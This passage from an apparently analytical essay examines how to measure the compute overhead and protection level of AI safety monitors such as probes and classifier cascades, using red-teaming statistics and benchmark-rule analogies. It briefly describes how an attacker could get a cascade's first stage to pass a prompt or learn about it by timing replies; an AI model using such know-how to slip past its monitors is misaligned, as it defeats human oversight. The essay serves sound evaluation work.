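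Khatri also timed the inline probes directly. Eight of the larger ones took 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model needs to generate a token. This measurement is better evidence than the throughput test because it doesn't depend on a small difference between two large, noisy numbers. However, it covers only the time inside the probes, not the time spent copying activations to them, so the full overhead may be somewhat higher.

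The 2.7% would not apply on a GPU either. Khatri points out that a GPU generates tokens much faster, so the same probe time would be a larger share of the total. If the model took 10 milliseconds per token, the probe's 1.28 milliseconds would be 13% of that.

### How many runs a small overhead needs

One can estimate the smallest overhead that three repeats would reveal. Assume that runs with and without probes are independent, follow a bell curve and each have a standard deviation s of 5%. Assume also the usual standards for such tests, which are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With n runs on each side, the smallest detectable difference is about

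(1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n).

For three runs this gives 11%. The formula treats s as known, but the developer has to estimate it from those few runs, which raises the figure to about 15%. An overhead of 2.7% would usually go undetected.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of runs needed on each side to detect a difference d:

n = 2 × (2.80 × s / d)².

To detect a 1% overhead, Khatri would have needed about 390 runs with probes and 390 without. Each run takes about 48 seconds, so the test would take ten and a half hours and could run overnight. Reducing the noise is more efficient, because halving s cuts the number of runs to a quarter.

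The simplest way to do this is to run the model with and without probes back to back and analyse the difference within each pair. If the laptop is hot, both runs slow down, and most of the slowdown cancels out in the difference. The number of pairs needed is (2.80 × s_d / d)², where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The table applies the two formulas to an overhead of 1%.

| Design | Standard deviation | Runs needed |
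|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, noise as in Khatri's baseline | 5% per run | About 390 on each side |
| Separate runs, tighter control | 2.2% per run | 76 on each side |
| Pairs, where shared conditions cause 90% of the variance | 2.2% per difference | About 40 pairs |
| Pairs, where nearly all the noise cancels | 1% per difference | 8 pairs, or 10 after a small-sample correction |

The order of runs within each pair should be random. If the baseline always runs first, any bias from the order affects every pair, and adding more pairs won't remove it. Lin and colleagues partly guarded against this by alternating their runs with and without PGuard.

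Bulej and colleagues run both programs at the same moment, each on its own processor core in the same rented machine, so outside disturbances affect both. Compared with randomly interleaved runs, this made confidence intervals 5 times narrower on average for one set of benchmarks and 37 times narrower for another. Since the width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, a fivefold narrowing would otherwise take about 25 times as many runs. The method is harder to apply to a large language model on a GPU, because two copies running at once would compete for the same memory and arithmetic units, a problem that alternating runs avoids.

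Bulej and colleagues also compared programs with themselves, which any developer can do before testing a safety tool. If two sets of identical runs differ by 3%, the test can't measure a 1% overhead. Khatri's scenario with the library but no probes is close to such a check, and it showed an apparent gain of 2.9%.

Some systems vary so little between runs that a few runs are enough to detect a small overhead. With the 0.31% variation reported in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, three runs with the tool and three without would be enough to detect an overhead of about 1%. To judge whether a small overhead is real, readers therefore need both the number of runs and the variation between them.

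### Did protection stay the same?

A saving in compute means little if protection fell. Protection is much harder to measure than speed, because red-teamers may need weeks to find a single serious vulnerability, while a server completes thousands of requests an hour. Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from models guarded by each of their four systems. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

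The table gives their counts. The last column adds exact 95% intervals, calculated as if every attempt were independent.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

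The production system has the lowest rate, but the intervals overlap so much that a true rate of 15 per million would be consistent with all four results.

An exact test compares the last-generation and production systems. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and 22.2% of their attempts were against the production system. If both systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of being in the production system. The chance that at most one of the 14 would be there is

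0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the new system if there were no real difference. It is about one in seven, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from less than a hundredth to 1.8, so the new system could be far harder to break than the old one, or somewhat easier. If twice as many attempts had found two vulnerabilities, the rate would be the same but the p-value would fall to about 0.05.

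The evidence is even weaker for the comparison with the exchange classifier, the baseline for the 40x saving. Red-teamers found only three vulnerabilities in those two systems combined. The production system's vulnerability rate could be anywhere from about a hundredth of the exchange classifier's to 11 times as high. Nothing here suggests that protection fell, but the counts can't rule out a large drop.

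The data give somewhat better support for reading each answer together with its prompt, as all three newer systems do. Together, these systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation (one-sided p-value of about 0.045). This is still weak evidence, because it comes from grouping the systems after seeing the results.

### Why the true uncertainty is larger

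The intervals and p-values wrongly assume that attempts are independent. A red-teamer usually spends many attempts refining one idea, and one skilled person may find several vulnerabilities. Attempts on the production system averaged about one every 32 seconds of red-teaming, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. The 198,000 attempts therefore contain much less information than 198,000 independent attempts would.

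A similar problem arises when researchers run the same test questions repeatedly. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. Treating every run as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The factor for red-teaming may be quite different, but the intervals would probably still be too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues could reduce this error by publishing results for each red-teamer, so that readers could treat people rather than attempts as the independent units.

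The test conditions also changed between systems. Before testing the two-stage cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. The guarded model changed too. The higher reward and the samples probably made red-teaming more effective, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. The new questions may have been easier or harder than the old ones.

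The number of attempts depends partly on the system under test. The count includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. A classifier that catches more attacks could therefore bring more users into the count, which would lower its vulnerability rate.

### Other evidence of protection

Cunningham and colleagues report that the only vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest find in any other system. But a system with 13 finds has 13 chances of a quick one, so its minimum time will tend to be lower even if each vulnerability is just as hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this measure depends strongly on the amount of red-teaming. The average is a fairer comparison, but the production system's average is also based on that one find.

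They also looked for universal jailbreaks, defined here as attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found four against the last generation, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. They found none against the production system in about 1,736 hours. This is encouraging, but at the last generation's rate, that many attempts would yield only 1.1 on average, with about a 32% chance of none. If hours of work were independent, the result would still be consistent with one universal jailbreak every 580 hours.

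A system can have a universal jailbreak even if a test finds none. Participants in the reward programme did not find one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The offline experiment behind the 100x saving is more informative about the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues ran about 7,000 saved exchanges through each one, with thresholds set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. Because each classifier was tested on the same attacks, the comparison is paired and differences between attackers cancel out. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks through, almost matching the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together stopped more attacks than that classifier alone, which is good evidence that adding a probe need not weaken detection of known attacks. But the attackers could not adapt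 their attacks to the new classifiers, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the production system would hold out against someone who could.

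## Disclosing hardware, software and workload

Repeated runs show how much a measurement varies on one system. Whether the result would hold on another depends on the chip, the software and the traffic, so a report has to describe all three. Hoefler and Belli's ninth rule is to document the set-up and the values that each varied factor took, such as batch sizes of 1, 8 and 64 in a test of a probe. Their tenth is to report the methods used to measure, synchronise and summarise parallel timings.

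The tenth rule matters even for a single GPU, because the CPU hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting. If a program stops its timer without waiting for the GPU to finish, it measures only the time taken to hand over the work. A profiler, which records where the time goes, can also distort the result. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 and on an L4, a cheaper Nvidia chip with about one eleventh of the memory bandwidth. Generating a token took 17 milliseconds on the H100 and 63 on the L4. With a profiler attached, it took 54 milliseconds on the H100 and 64 on the L4, which would make the two chips seem almost equally fast to someone who saw only those times.

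### What to disclose about a safety tool

| Item | How it can change the overhead |
|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | A fixed delay is a larger share of the time on a faster chip |
| Numerical precision | If the guarded model runs faster at low precision, the same check adds a larger percentage |
| Serving software, version and execution mode | Some probes prevent optimisations that the unguarded model uses |
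| Batch size and load | Spare capacity hides extra work on a quiet server |
| Prompt and output lengths | A check on the prompt runs once, while the guarded model's time grows with its answer |
| Guarded model | Any given check adds a larger percentage to a small model |
| Shared or separate hardware | A separate chip adds to the bill without lowering throughput, and a shared one loses memory |
| Activations captured | Copying many of them to the CPU can take longer than scoring them |

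A report of a model's precision needs more detail than the number of bits. On the L4, Chen's model took 62.3 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights. Three versions with roughly 4-bit weights took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds, depending on the software that handled the compressed weights. A check that takes 1 millisecond per token would add 1.6% to the 16-bit model's time, and between 1.7% and 5.8% to the time of a roughly 4-bit version.

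A safety tool that shares GPUs with a model can reduce throughput more by occupying memory than by doing arithmetic. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that runs probes and similar tools inside vLLM. The researchers installed five sparse autoencoders on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the autoencoders took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. Switching off the autoencoders' arithmetic raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning their memory to users' caches raised it by another 20%, because the server could then handle about 50 conversations at once instead of 35.

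The number of activations captured matters because the link between GPU and CPU has limited capacity. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies activations out of a running model. When the model was only processing prompts, capturing at a small set of points added 13% to 32% to the running time, while capturing at all 325 points added 575% to 726%.

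Disclosing these items takes little space. Blum and colleagues state the version of vLLM (0.11.1, with default settings), the type and number of GPUs, and the load (250 prompts, sent as fast as the server would accept them). Their main tests used 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens. They discarded the first three runs of each configuration and summarised the other seven. MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks for AI hardware, requires disclosure forms for much the same information.

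### How a probe can slow the model it reads

The CPU has to launch every kernel that runs on the GPU. Chen counts about 280 launches per token for the 7-billion-parameter model. On a fast chip, these launches take a noticeable share of the time. vLLM therefore records the sequence of kernels once, in what Nvidia calls a CUDA graph, and replays it with a single command. *DeltaServe* (2026) explains that serving systems can often record a whole decode step, because its shape is stable from one token to the next. Prompts vary in length, so the systems replay only parts of prefill.

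Researchers usually attach a probe with a hook, a Python function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes. Replay repeats the GPU's work without running Python, so the hook doesn't run. Khatri's library therefore supports vLLM only in eager mode, in which the CPU launches each kernel separately. In that mode, neither the probe nor the guarded model benefits from replay.

Chen measured that benefit for a single user in PyTorch, the framework vLLM is built on. The table adds a hypothetical probe that takes 0.3 milliseconds per token on either chip.

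| Milliseconds per token | H100 | L4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, no probe | 11.78 | 62.77 |
| Eager mode, no probe | 14.83 | 64.52 |
| Eager mode with the probe | 15.13 | 64.82 |
| Overhead against the eager baseline | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Overhead against the replay baseline | 28% | 3.3% |

The right baseline is the unguarded model as the operator would normally run it. A developer who runs both the baseline and the guarded model in eager mode will report a 2% overhead on the H100, but an operator who has been using replay will see each token take 28% longer after installing the probe. The gap between the two figures is largest for a few users on a fast chip, but with four users and 16,384 tokens of context each, replay made Chen's H100 only 1.04x as fast.

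Blum and colleagues used vLLM with replay as their baseline. They had two research tools that run in eager mode, NNsight and TransformerLens, adjust the activations of one layer. The average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens. OrigaMI, which puts the same operation inside the recording, added 1.2%. The loss of replay probably explains only part of this difference, since the research tools also run their own code on the CPU at each step.

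A probe inside the recording can still have a high overhead. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes a monitoring tool, built for engineers rather than for safety, that ran within replay and still cut throughput by 52.8%. The usual remedy is to run the monitor on only one call in 64. However, the instruction to skip calls was written in Python, so it took effect only while vLLM was making the recording. The recordings contained no monitor, so the test showed no overhead because nothing was monitored during replay. Developers should therefore report how many tokens a probe scored during the timing test.

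The software's version can affect the result as much as the execution mode does, and often changes the mode itself. Yu and colleagues tested vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in for reading activations, and found that it multiplied the time to the first token by 10 to 15 even at one request per second. Their test copied out the activations of every layer, far more than most probes need. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a new version that captures activations inside the recording by default, and reports only a small slowdown in decoding. If a developer reports using "vLLM Hook" without giving the version, readers can't tell which result applies.

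### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

Some developers know all these details and choose not to publish them. In 2025 Anthropic published *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that tested how well a monitor can detect dangerous prompts if it reuses the guarded model's computation. The classifiers read only prompts, which the guarded model also reads, so they could share its work. Cunningham and colleagues note that prompts account for most of the tokens the system processes.

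They compared three kinds of monitor, all built on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family:

- Separate classifiers of four sizes, using roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the guarded model's compute.
- Linear probes on the guarded model's activations. One version averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Another scored every token and kept a moving average, E_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × E_{t−1}, where s_t is the score at token t, and used the highest value of E. The third added a suffix to the prompt, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and read the activations at the last token.
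- A copy of the guarded model's last layer, retrained as a classifier. It used the same kind of suffix and shared all the earlier layers with the guarded model.

The training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of them not used in training. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers who had got harmful answers out of an earlier system. To compare the monitors, Cunningham and colleagues averaged each one's detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to low rates.

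The retrained layer did slightly better than the largest separate classifier. The moving-average and suffix probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, probably because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

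Cunningham and colleagues then put each monitor in front of a classifier as large as the guarded model. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, with no significant loss of detection. The comparison favors the cascade, because running the large classifier on every prompt would double the compute per prompt.

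For commercial reasons, Cunningham and colleagues could not report the actual compute use, which depends on the model's architecture and the lengths of users' prompts. They assumed 0.1% of the guarded model's FLOPs for the averaging probes, 3% for the suffix probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. They described the 0.1% and 4.25% figures as illustrative.

The detection results are also limited because the red-teamers had attacked other models without knowing about these monitors, as Cunningham and colleagues state prominently. A probe might do worse against someone attacking it directly, partly because it is built into the model under attack. In a cascade, if an attacker gets the first stage to score a prompt as clearly harmless, the prompt never reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues say that developers need to test such attacks before deploying any of these monitors. Anthropic's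 later production system, which has a probe as its first stage, went through red-teaming.

### If the illustrative costs are wrong

The detection results don't depend on the compute figures, but the claims about compute savings are less secure. The last column of the table gives the compute used by the separate classifiers that detected about as much.

| Monitor | Assumed overhead | If twice as high | If five times as high | Separate classifiers with similar detection |
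|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% to 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 6% | 15% | 2% to 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 8.5% | 21% | 25% |

Even at five times its assumed compute, the moving-average probe would still use the least compute of any option at its level of detection. The suffix probe, at five times its assumed compute, would use more than the 9% classifier, which detects more. The retrained layer would still save two thirds of the large classifier's compute if it used twice the estimate, but only about 15% if it used five times the estimate.

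The cascade's tenfold saving also depends on which monitor comes first. Suppose the cascade uses exactly 10% of the large classifier's compute. With the moving-average probe first, the second stage uses almost all of that 10%, and underestimating the probe's compute fivefold reduces the saving only to 9.6x. With the retrained layer first, underestimating its compute twofold reduces the saving to 7x, and underestimating it fivefold reduces the saving to 3.7x.

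A fivefold error in the retrained layer's cost is plausible, because the suffix adds the same number of tokens to every prompt, however short. For a model with L layers, a suffix of S tokens and prompts of n tokens, the overhead relative to processing the prompt is roughly

1/L + S/n.

The suffix that Cunningham and colleagues print is about 130 tokens long. They assume an overhead of 4.25% but do not say how they chose it. That figure would fit a model with 80 layers (1.25%) and prompts of about 4,300 tokens (3%). With 80 layers, the overhead would be twice as high for prompts of 1,800 tokens and five times as high for prompts of 650.

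For prompts shorter than about 400 tokens, the retrained layer would need more compute than the large separate classifier, even allowing for the suffix the classifier also has to read. Prompts average 211 and 247 tokens in the two collections of chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used. If a company with similar traffic copied Anthropic's design to save compute, it would use more. Claude's prompts are probably much longer, since they can include documents, operator instructions and earlier turns.

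The moving-average probe needs no suffix and does very little arithmetic, so 0.1% may well be too high as a FLOP count, but it could be far too low as an estimate of added running time. Going by Chen's measurements, if attaching the probe forced the whole server into eager mode, each token could take 26% longer for a single user on an H100. That increase would be 260 times the 0.1% estimate. Anthropic controls its own serving software and can presumably avoid this, but a company that installs an open-source probe may not be able to.

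### Secrecy and the ways around it

The commercial reasons for secrecy are as real here as for Anthropic's production system. A competitor who knew the true overhead of one retrained layer and the average prompt length could use the formula above to estimate how many layers the model has. Prompt lengths also give some indication of how customers use the product.

The security argument is weaker for compute overhead than for other details. An escalation threshold might help an attacker, but an overhead figure of 0.1% or 0.5% would be of little help in getting past a probe. Cunningham and colleagues had already published the probe's formula and the full text of the suffix, which would be more useful to an attacker who knew the company was using them. If a cascade's second stage makes users wait, attackers can also learn something about the cascade by timing its replies.

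Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the monitors are as cheap as Anthropic suggests, and it prevents other companies from working out what the same design would cost them. Several kinds of partial disclosure would give them some of the information they need.

One option is to repeat the measurement on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) does this for probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and its code is public. The test ran 2,000 prompts one at a time, and the model generated only one token in reply to each.

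| Set-up | Milliseconds per prompt | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model alone | 26.4 | – |
| With the simplest probe | 29.7 | 12% |
| With the most complex probe | 40.3 | 52% |
| After a 0.78-billion-parameter classifier | 88.3 | 234% |
| After Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters | 123.2 | 366% |

The simplest probe has about 3,000 weights, a millionth as many as the guarded model, and still added 12% to the running time. The classifier has 0.78 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the guarded model, but added more than twice the guarded model's running time. Neither result would be easy to predict from FLOPs. The percentages won't transfer to Claude, because the guarded model is small and its answers are as short as possible. If the guarded model wrote 200 tokens, the 3.2 milliseconds the simplest probe spends on the prompt would be well under 1% of the total. An open-weight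 test is most useful to other companies when its workload resembles theirs.

Open models also allow outsiders to repeat the detection half of such a study. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) includes a monitor trained on a different model, Ling-3.0-flash, with the objective from Anthropic's 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The monitor averaged an F1 score of 86.5 on eight tests of harmful answers, compared with 85.4 with ordinary training. This supports the training method but can't confirm Anthropic's compute figures.

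Companies can also publish normalised figures, which give a tool's resource use as a share of the guarded model's, with a range for different conditions. Yu and colleagues report an overhead of 0.4% to 6.8% across three open models and several batch sizes when they processed requests in bulk. Anthropic's 2026 paper gives normalised compute for four systems, but only as single values. For the 2025 study, Anthropic could have published the formula 1/L + S/n and a range of results for prompts of 500 to 20,000 tokens, using the layer counts of well-known open models. Another company could then have put in its own values without Anthropic revealing anything about Claude.

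Neither of these approaches can verify the overhead a company reports for its own systems. An outside auditor could do this by running the test under a confidentiality agreement and publishing a limited finding, for example that the true overhead was within a factor of two of the stated figure. The auditor would need access to the serving system as well as the final numbers, to check that the baseline used replay and that the probe actually ran. Readers would have to trust the auditor, and other companies would still not know how much overhead the method would add on their own systems.

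Publishing the measurement code has the fewest drawbacks, because a timing script need not contain anything about the model it times. Khatri's script is public and uses the same prompts in every scenario. Khatri also names the processor and the main software versions, and specifies a set of GPU tests on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the only overhead measurements published so far come from a laptop, where noise hid any effect. Yu and colleagues have also released their tool. If Anthropic published its script and ran it on both Claude and an open model, outsiders could repeat the open-model test and see exactly what the Claude test had measured, even if the Claude results stayed private.

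## Selective results and the rulebooks that limit them

A company can describe its hardware, software and traffic in full, publish only correct numbers, and still mislead readers by leaving out the tests that went badly. This is cherry-picking, which means choosing results to report because they are favourable, without telling readers about the choice.

Some selection is legitimate, since no developer can test everything. A guardrail built to catch questions about chemical weapons doesn't need a test of how well it detects hate speech. Under Hoefler and Belli's second rule, authors who use only part of a benchmark or a machine should give the reason, which separates focus from cherry-picking. A good reason applies whatever the results are. "Our tool doesn't look for hate speech" meets that condition, but "Those tests were unrepresentative" may not if the developer decided so only after seeing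 the scores. The security survey found that unexplained subsets were one of the most common flaws.

Developers can select four different things:

| Selected | Example from computing | Equivalent for a safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Leaving out the programs that a defence slows most | Pricing a cascade on simple, harmless prompts |
| Measurement window | Measuring a supercomputer's power while it is low | Timing a monitor at night, when the server has spare capacity |
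| Configuration | Reporting only the problem size at which a machine wins | Quoting only the batch size with the largest speedup |
| Run | Publishing the fastest of many runs | The same |

The choice of configuration can greatly change the reported speedup. Islam and colleagues published all six of their speedups, which ranged from 3.5x to 133x. A developer who published only the 133x figure would have reported an accurate result, but for only one configuration.

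The effect of choosing the best run is smaller and easy to calculate. If running times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the fastest of three runs will be about 4.2% faster than the average, and the fastest of ten about 7.7% faster. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used tests of computer speed, limits this choice. Under the rules for its 2026 processor tests, testers either run the test three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower result. With the same 5% variation, a tester who saves time by running only twice will publish a figure about 2.8% slower than the average. The rule reduces the benefit of a lucky run, but a tester could still repeat the whole procedure and submit the best set.

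### The Green500 and the end of the run

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, measured as the FLOPs per second they achieve on Linpack for each watt of power. Power is harder to measure than speed, because a supercomputer can draw several megawatts and often shares its supply with other equipment. The list therefore accepted three levels of measurement. At Level 1, the easiest, submitters could measure one sixty-fourth of the machine during one fifth of the main computation and scale up the result. They could choose which fifth, as long as it avoided the first and last tenths.

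This was reasonable while machines drew steady power. In *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements*, Scogland, Azose and colleagues compared different parts of the run on four machines. The last column of the table shows how much more efficient each machine would look if only the final fifth of the run counted.

| Machine | Type | Average power (kW) | First fifth | Final fifth | Apparent gain |
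|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse | CPU | 398.7 | 398.1 | 398.2 | 0.1% |
| Sequoia | CPU | 11,503 | 11,629 | 11,244 | 2.3% |
| Piz Daint | CPU and GPU | 833.4 | 873.8 | 698.4 | 19% |
| L-CSC | CPU and GPU | 59.1 | 63.9 | 46.8 | 26% |

Linpack works through a shrinking matrix, so towards the end there is too little work to keep the GPUs busy and their power draw falls. The submitted speed is still the average for the whole run, so measuring power only near the end overstates the system's efficiency.

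In November 2013, the operators of the TSUBAME-KFC cluster reduced their measured power by 10.9% by choosing the best measurement interval. This raised the machine's apparent efficiency by about 12% without saving any electricity. The operators of L-CSC, which took first place a year later, could have submitted an efficiency figure 23.9% higher by moving the interval, again without saving electricity. That increase would have been larger than the gap between first and third place.

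Besides the window, submitters could choose which part of the machine to measure, and some chips need less voltage than others to run at the same speed. In a machine with 210 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), the old rule required measurements on only four, enough to estimate total power to within about 3.2%. Level 1 also left out the network, storage and cooling. *Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500* (Scogland, 2014) reports that the efficiency of the German machine SuperMUC fell 16%, from 1,055 to 887 million FLOPs per second per watt, when the measurement covered everything.

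A rule change removed most of these choices. The EE HPC Working Group's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* requires even Level 1 submitters to measure power throughout the main computation. They must include the network and normally at least a tenth of the machine or 15 nodes, whichever is larger, so the 210-node machine now needs 21. Feng (2021) lists the same minimum fraction in slides about the Green500, six years after the change.

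Two details of the new rules would suit safety tools. First, the power measurement has to cover exactly the period used to measure speed. Similarly, a developer who measures a cascade's detection rate during an attack should measure its compute over the same period, not over an average week. Second, the Green500 lets submitters estimate the network's power if they can't measure it, but the estimate has to be an upper bound, based on the maximum that the manufacturer specifies for each part. Estimating therefore makes the result look worse, which gives submitters a reason to measure. Similarly, a developer whose probe runs on a separate GPU could count the whole GPU as part of the tool's compute unless measurements show that the tool needs less.

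### Intel's compiler and one test in ten

The SPEC case concerns tuning for a known test. SPEC distributes its processor tests as source code, and testers choose the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. A compiler can contain a shortcut that speeds up one of the test programs and almost nothing else, which raises the score without making customers' own programs faster. The rules in force at the time (SPEC, 2020) required any method used to raise a score to speed up a wider class of programs than the tests themselves. SPEC also admitted that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimisation from one aimed only at the tests.

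SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler broke its rules by using prior knowledge of the code and data of one test, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the ruling affected more than 2,600 published results and cites an estimate that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%.

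A rise of 9% sounds modest, but the overall score is the geometric mean of ten tests. For one test to raise it by 9% alone, that test has to run

1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4

times as fast. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the pattern in published scores. It compares a server tested with the affected compiler with one that had newer, faster Intel chips and a compiler without the shortcut. The newer server won nine of the ten tests and lost clearly on xalancbmk. The two servers came from different manufacturers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the compiler, but a faster chip with nearly the same design should not have lost only there.

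SPEC refused to publish new results that used the shortcut and attached a note to the old ones, which remain in its database for historical reference, although news reports described them as invalidated. SPEC (2023) published a score of 282 for a server from the company xFusion in April 2023, and the version of the report generated in January 2024 carries the note. The note gives no corrected score. If the shortcut raised that server's score by the full 9%, the score without it would have been about 259. Intel had already removed the shortcut from its compiler by the time SPEC added the notes, as ServeTheHome points out, so buyers had been comparing servers on the inflated scores until then.

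The xFusion result also shows that the company publishing a figure may not be the one that tuned for the test, because the server maker used a compiler that Intel supplied. Similarly, a company that buys a guardrail and publishes its detection rate may not know which test prompts the guardrail's developer trained on.

SPEC's 2026 rules ban "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC test that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written programs. A method counts as a special if it recognises the test by name or depends on information that could only have come from the test. A method is acceptable if it speeds up part of at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off. If a tester can show that neither criterion is met, or that both are, the committee weighs further signs listed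 in the rules, such as whether the method's conditions are too specific to occur in practice.

### How MLPerf limits the choices

An AI model can run faster by giving worse answers, a problem that matters less for ordinary programs. MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has to solve this problem. SPEC's guide to the 2026 tests quotes an unknown programmer who offers to make anything run as fast as you like if the answers don't have to be correct.

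MLPerf's solution is a fixed quality target. Kanter's slides on the test for training models give the example of 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* also defines each test for inference (running a trained model) by a dataset and a quality target. A company that compresses a model to make it faster can submit the result only if the compressed model still reaches the target.

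Submissions fall into two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model on the same data, prepared in the same way, so companies compete only on hardware and software. The open division allows other models and methods, but its results are not directly comparable (AIwire, 2025). The separation lets companies show a new idea without presenting it as a win under equal conditions.

A standard program, the load generator, sends the requests, so submitters can't choose a request pattern that suits their system. In the "offline" scenario, it sends all the requests at once and measures throughput. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive at random moments, and the result is the highest rate at which the system answers 99% of requests within a time limit. A system can do well offline and badly as a server if it gains throughput by holding requests until it has a large batch.

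Large samples limit the effect of chance. A table from MLCommons that includes older versions of the tests lists a minimum of 270,336 queries for the server scenario. If queries are independent, a sample of that size measures the share of late answers to within about 0.05 percentage points, with 99% confidence. A developer who times a guardrail on 1,000 prompts would have an uncertainty of about 0.8 points, almost as large as the 1% share being measured.

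Submitters also supply system descriptions and source code for replication. MLCommons's general rules provide for compliance tests, and a committee oversees review before publication.

The rules also apply to marketing after results are published. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparing an MLPerf result with one from outside MLPerf or from an incompatible version. Any difference in version, division, scenario or number of chips must appear in the main text, table or figure that contains the comparison. This requirement addresses the same problem as Bailey's guideline that a figure should not mislead someone who reads nothing else.

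Companies still choose which tests to enter. When MLCommons published version 6.0 of the inference tests in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places, each emphasising different models, scenarios and system sizes, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026). Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that only Nvidia submitted results for every model and that Google didn't submit its current AI chip. SPEC is stricter because a tester needs results for every program in a suite to calculate the overall score.

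### Fixing the level of protection

For a safety tool, the quality target would be a fixed detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. For example, a test might measure how much compute a tool needs to catch 90% of a set of attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless requests. Both numbers are necessary because a developer could use very little compute to meet a detection target alone by flagging almost everything, or a false positive target alone by flagging almost nothing.

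A target like this can change a claim by orders of magnitude. McKenzie and colleagues reported a millionfold saving for a probe alone, but a 2.5x saving for a cascade that had to match the monitor's AUROC.

Low false positive rates take a lot of data to check. A tool that flags 10 of 10,000 harmless requests has a measured rate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 flags in 100,000 requests, the interval narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%. Most developers can run a test that large because harmless requests are easy to collect, but varied and realistic attacks are much harder to find.

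MLPerf's closed division would need one change to suit safety tools, which is in what it holds fixed. It fixes the model because the companies are selling hardware and software. If a test of safety tools fixed the classifier, it would compare only the software that runs it. A closed division for safety tools should fix the guarded model, the chips, the traffic and the level of protection, and let developers choose between a probe, a classifier and a cascade. Tools that need a different guarded model, or that cannot reach the required level of protection, would go in the open division with the differences stated.

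### Two kinds of traffic

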